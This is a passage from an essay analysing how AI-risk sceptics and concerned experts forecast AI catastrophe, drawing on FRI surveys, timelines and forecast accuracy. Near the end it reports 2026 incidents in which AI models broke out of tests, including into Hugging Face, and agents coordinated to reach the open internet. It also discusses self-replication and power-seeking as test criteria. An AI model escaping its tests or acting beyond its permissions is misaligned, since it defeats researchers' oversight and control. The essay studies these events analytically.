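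Even this question would not close much of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the example of Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael, at 22.9%, who start 22.7 points apart. If METR finds these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, leaving them 30.3 points apart. If it does not, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would be 19.2 points. With a 22% chance of a yes, which is a compromise between their two forecasts, the expected gap is

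0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

They would be about one point closer on average, and only because Yael would become less worried if nothing happened.

The METR question fits the sceptics' preference for real demonstrations over theory. However, FRI found that four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, would not change the median forecast in either group. One concerned participant thought such behaviour was too easy to demonstrate to mean much. Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show it, and expected that people would respond by not trusting AI to act on its own.

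Another question came close to the test proposed earlier, of offering people an argument of the rival kind that supports their own conclusion. FRI asked participants to imagine that, by 2030, someone had solved alignment in theory and most people who had thought about it carefully agreed the solution should work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. The median concerned participant's estimate of the danger would then drop from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. Someone defending the conclusion that AI is safe should welcome a theoretical proof of it, so the sceptics' indifference looks more like a general distrust of theory than a defence of their conclusion. But someone who already thinks the danger is tiny has little need for a solution to it, and the concerned group would have chosen the panel that decided whether the solution counted.

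Members of the same group disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean. FRI asked participants what they would think if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said this would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show how powerful AI had become. The concerned group split six to five. If members of each group simply interpreted evidence to suit their side, they should have agreed with one another more.

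### Other adversarial collaborations

Few people change their minds completely in an adversarial collaboration on any subject. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, though many better understood afterward when it held and when their opponents' theory did.

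These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people, but everyone who replied came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one, so the figures leave out scholars who had given up on their opponents halfway. Some of the replies also suggest that the process doesn't eliminate pride. One scholar reported that the data had supported his or her own model, and that the other team should have changed its views but was slow to do so.

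Those scholars had an advantage over FRI's participants, because they could design an experiment together and see the result. In one project, a team changed its mind after discovering that its choice of analysis had caused part of the contradiction between its results and the existing model. FRI's participants could agree on a question for METR, but they could not learn the answer before the project ended.

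FRI's project did no worse than the others if we count only how many people changed their views. Fifteen of its 22 participants revised their forecasts, not counting a corrected typing error, and eleven of those moved towards the other side. But a sceptic who goes from 0.10% to 0.12% counts the same as the concerned participant who went from 60% to 30%. Isch and colleagues asked scholars whether and why their beliefs had shifted but didn't measure how far, so some of the 34% may have moved as little as the median sceptic did.

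## How accurate each group has been on AI, and whether it changed its mind

Superforecasters and AI specialists have so far been about equally accurate on AI overall. If one group's method had clearly produced better forecasts, people who kept to the other would seem to be defending their profession. Specialists gave higher probabilities to the AI progress that occurred, but superforecasters have since raised their expectations and now give a slightly earlier date for human-level AI than a panel of experts does. These results don't show which group is right about catastrophe.

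### The first results from the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, the ones with answers by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

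On AI, both groups expected too little, and superforecasters expected less than the experts did:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
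| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' average forecast was about two and a half times the superforecasters', but the experts also thought each result would probably not happen. On the Brier scale used earlier, where lower is better, a 2.3% forecast of the olympiad gold scores 1.91, an 8.6% forecast scores 1.67, and a 50% forecast scores 0.5.

The table can look like a decisive win for the experts. Dividing their probability by the superforecasters' in each row gives likelihood ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, they would together be about 65 times as probable on the experts' view of AI as on the superforecasters':

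2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

But the results are far from independent, because most of them came from the same general improvement in language models. Someone who treats them as a single surprise should use a factor of two to four. That is a good reason to trust the experts somewhat more about the speed of AI progress, but it is not nearly enough to settle an argument about method.

The experts' advantage also disappears on climate technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did,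 which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect a general expectation of progress as well as knowledge of how AI works.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The result supports starting from an assumption of no change on most questions, though that assumption would have missed the jump in AI's test scores. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. Combining many people's forecasts therefore seems to matter more for accuracy than choosing forecasters from the right profession.

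Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* offers two explanations for the groups' shared failure on AI. It may have been one large piece of bad luck, since a forecaster who was too low on one AI question was likely to be too low on the rest. Or AI may be a field in which the usual winning strategy, starting from a base rate and adjusting a little, does worse than reasoning from a big idea, such as the claim that models improve predictably as they grow. According to the blog, top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave it only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (a set of famous mathematics problems) that year. Repeated misses in the same direction make bad luck a less convincing explanation, particularly for people who had seen the earlier misses and could have corrected for them.

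Even if either side had clearly been more accurate on these questions, it would not necessarily be right about catastrophe. FRI divided the participants into four groups by their short-run accuracy and compared their forecasts of the main risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecast risk were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so they support neither the superforecasters' lower level of concern nor the specialists' higher one.

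Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued in 2024 that nobody has a sound basis for such forecasts, have not changed their minds either. They reposted their essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that the newer estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. Their objection applies only to existential risk, and Narayanan advises FRI's regular survey about AI, which he considers extremely valuable.

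### Whether the groups changed their timelines

That survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which FRI launched in June 2025. For the panel, FRI repeatedly questions AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the spring of 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). FRI defined AGI as an AI system on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

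The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Superforecasters also gave 80%. Assuming that happens, the median forecast year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

These years are easy to misread, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The chance of AGI by 2050 that the experts' medians imply is only

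0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

It reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. That is the 62.5th percentile of the experts' dates (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which falls between their median of 2050 and their 75th percentile of 2065.

In the XPT, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 2060, fourteen years later than the specialists'. In 2026, their date was three years earlier than the experts'. Superforecasters also expected faster progress on METR's time-horizon test, which measures the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. They expected a model to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the experts by 2030. If superforecasters' professional identity committed them to expecting little change, they should still have given later dates than the experts on both questions.

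The comparison with 2022 is rough, though. The XPT asked a different question and used a different definition, and its specialists included many people who study the dangers of AI. The newer panel has a broader mix of experts, so the move from 2046 to 2050 does not mean that the original specialists now expect AI to arrive later. XPT participants also argued for months, whereas experts on the newer panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

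A question that FRI put to the same people twice is better evidence of revision. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster and writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. FRI compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026:

| Average expected score for AI in 2040 | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
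|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

The gap roughly halved in nine months because superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts. The most common view among superforecasters went from AI being the technology of a decade in 2025 to the technology of a century in 2026. But most individuals changed little. Among the matched participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point.

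This is hard to explain if superforecasters are committed to the conclusion that AI will not change much. They may instead be committed to a method, since a superforecaster can raise her estimate by extending the trend in AI's test results without accepting any theory about machines' goals. This also fits what the sceptics said in 2023, that demonstrations would change their minds but theory would not.

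Some worried specialists have revised their forecasts in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again. Kokotajlo and Lifland published later dates soon after the *AI 2027* scenario even though doing so clearly hurt their reputations, which counts against the idea that they were simply protecting an alarming forecast.

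### Whether forecasts of catastrophe changed too

Forecasters can come to expect AGI sooner without becoming much more worried about catastrophe. In 2023 the median superforecaster already gave an 80% chance to Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build AI systems capable of seeking power by 2070. Raising that to 100%, with the other premises unchanged, would raise the superforecasters' 1% estimate for the whole argument to only 1.25%. Their doubts were about what the systems would do and whether people could contain them.

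In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the newer panel about catastrophe, using the same threshold as in the XPT. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

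| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Imagine an expert who accepts both figures for 2100 and thinks these are the only two possibilities. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her overall estimate is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If she then doubles the chance of rapid progress to 40%, her estimate rises by less than half, to 5.2%, because the slow scenario already carried some risk and doom is still far from certain in the rapid one.

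The median expert's 10% assumes the rapid scenario, yet it is slightly below the 12% that the XPT's specialists gave without assuming any speed of progress. The difference probably comes more from who is on the panel than from specialists becoming less worried. Individual specialists can be much more alarmed. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

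The median superforecaster on the panel gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. Yet 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI would have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts. A superforecaster can believe without contradiction that AI will be as important as electricity, that it will cause disasters, and that its benefits will outweigh the harm.

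Such a superforecaster and a worried specialist would disagree about the step from a disaster that kills 50 people to one that kills hundreds of millions. FRI found disagreement about this step in the panel's written explanations, where some people expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a larger one could happen. The same confidence in people's ability to cope kept superforecasters' estimates low on Carlsmith's later premises.

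The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only the experts' median forecasts for catastrophe, so it does not show how far superforecasters now are from them. The next survey, described in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked about benefits such as longer lives and did not repeat the catastrophe question. Testing directly whether AI's progress has changed superforecasters' minds about catastrophe would require the same people to answer the same question twice, as they did on AI's importance.

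### The strongest shared crux of 2023

In the 2023 collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether METR would find AI models able to survive on their own, and the answer could serve as a test. The median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold if it happened.

The question does not close until the end of 2030, but the events of 2026 are relevant to it. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers soon reported similar incidents. OpenAI and METR later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

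The agents in these incidents broke out of tests, which shows that they can get around some controls. For the question to resolve yes, they would also have to copy themselves, gather resources and keep running while people try to stop them, all in the real world. Still, a 1% chance now looks low for an outcome with four years left to happen.

The sceptics' own answers imply that they should respond before 2030. Treat the medians as one person's forecasts. If a yes would take her to 1%, a no must take her to about 0.09%, because the two have to average out to her original 0.1%. Suppose that the incidents persuade her that a yes is now 20% likely. Her estimate of catastrophe should become

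0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.09% = 0.27%

Her estimate nearly triples but remains far below the concerned group's 20%. She could reasonably raise it by less if the incidents also taught her something reassuring, for example that companies notice and contain such behaviour quickly. If she accepted that a yes had become much more likely, learned nothing reassuring, and still stayed at 0.1%, she would be breaking her own rule.

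FRI's 2026 surveys report medians for a much larger panel, so they cannot show whether any of the 22 participants have followed their own rules. Someone would have to ask those participants again and compare their new answers with their 2023 answers. Tetlock made that kind of comparison with political experts, and many had changed their minds less than they said they would. The same check applies to the concerned group, whose members should lower their estimates if 2030 ends without a yes, as Yael said she would.

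### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts too, and they have no career or colleagues to protect. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* judged that several had probably become as accurate as superforecasters on FRI's own benchmark. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting competition, for the first time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes parity because the superforecasters in FRI's comparison made their forecasts in July 2024 and worked largely alone. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but FRI also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age.

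Even an AI system as accurate as a superforecaster would not be a neutral judge of the dispute about AI. It learns from human writing, including much advice on forecasting, and may pick up superforecasters' habits. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with a company that builds such systems, describes their ability to base almost every part of a forecast on explicit base rates as a major advantage. A low estimate of catastrophe from such a system could therefore be just a faster application of the superforecasters' method. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasting systems have also underestimated AI progress. It reports that researchers at FRI considered telling one to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress, but said it would just raise all its AI estimates without working out what those views implied.

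The forecasts published so far do not clearly show that either group has been more accurate. Harford reports that the AI forecasters in a project involving Tetlock put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity by 2050 at less than 5%, which is compatible with most of what experts on FRI's panel said.

Experiments on these systems could be more informative than their opinions. A researcher could run the same model several times on the four short arguments about AI proposed earlier, giving it a superforecasting manual in some runs, papers on AI safety in others, and neither in the rest. If the model gave less weight to arguments about how AI works even without the manual, that would suggest that people could do the same without professional pride. If its ratings followed the material it was given, they would not be an independent judgment of the arguments.
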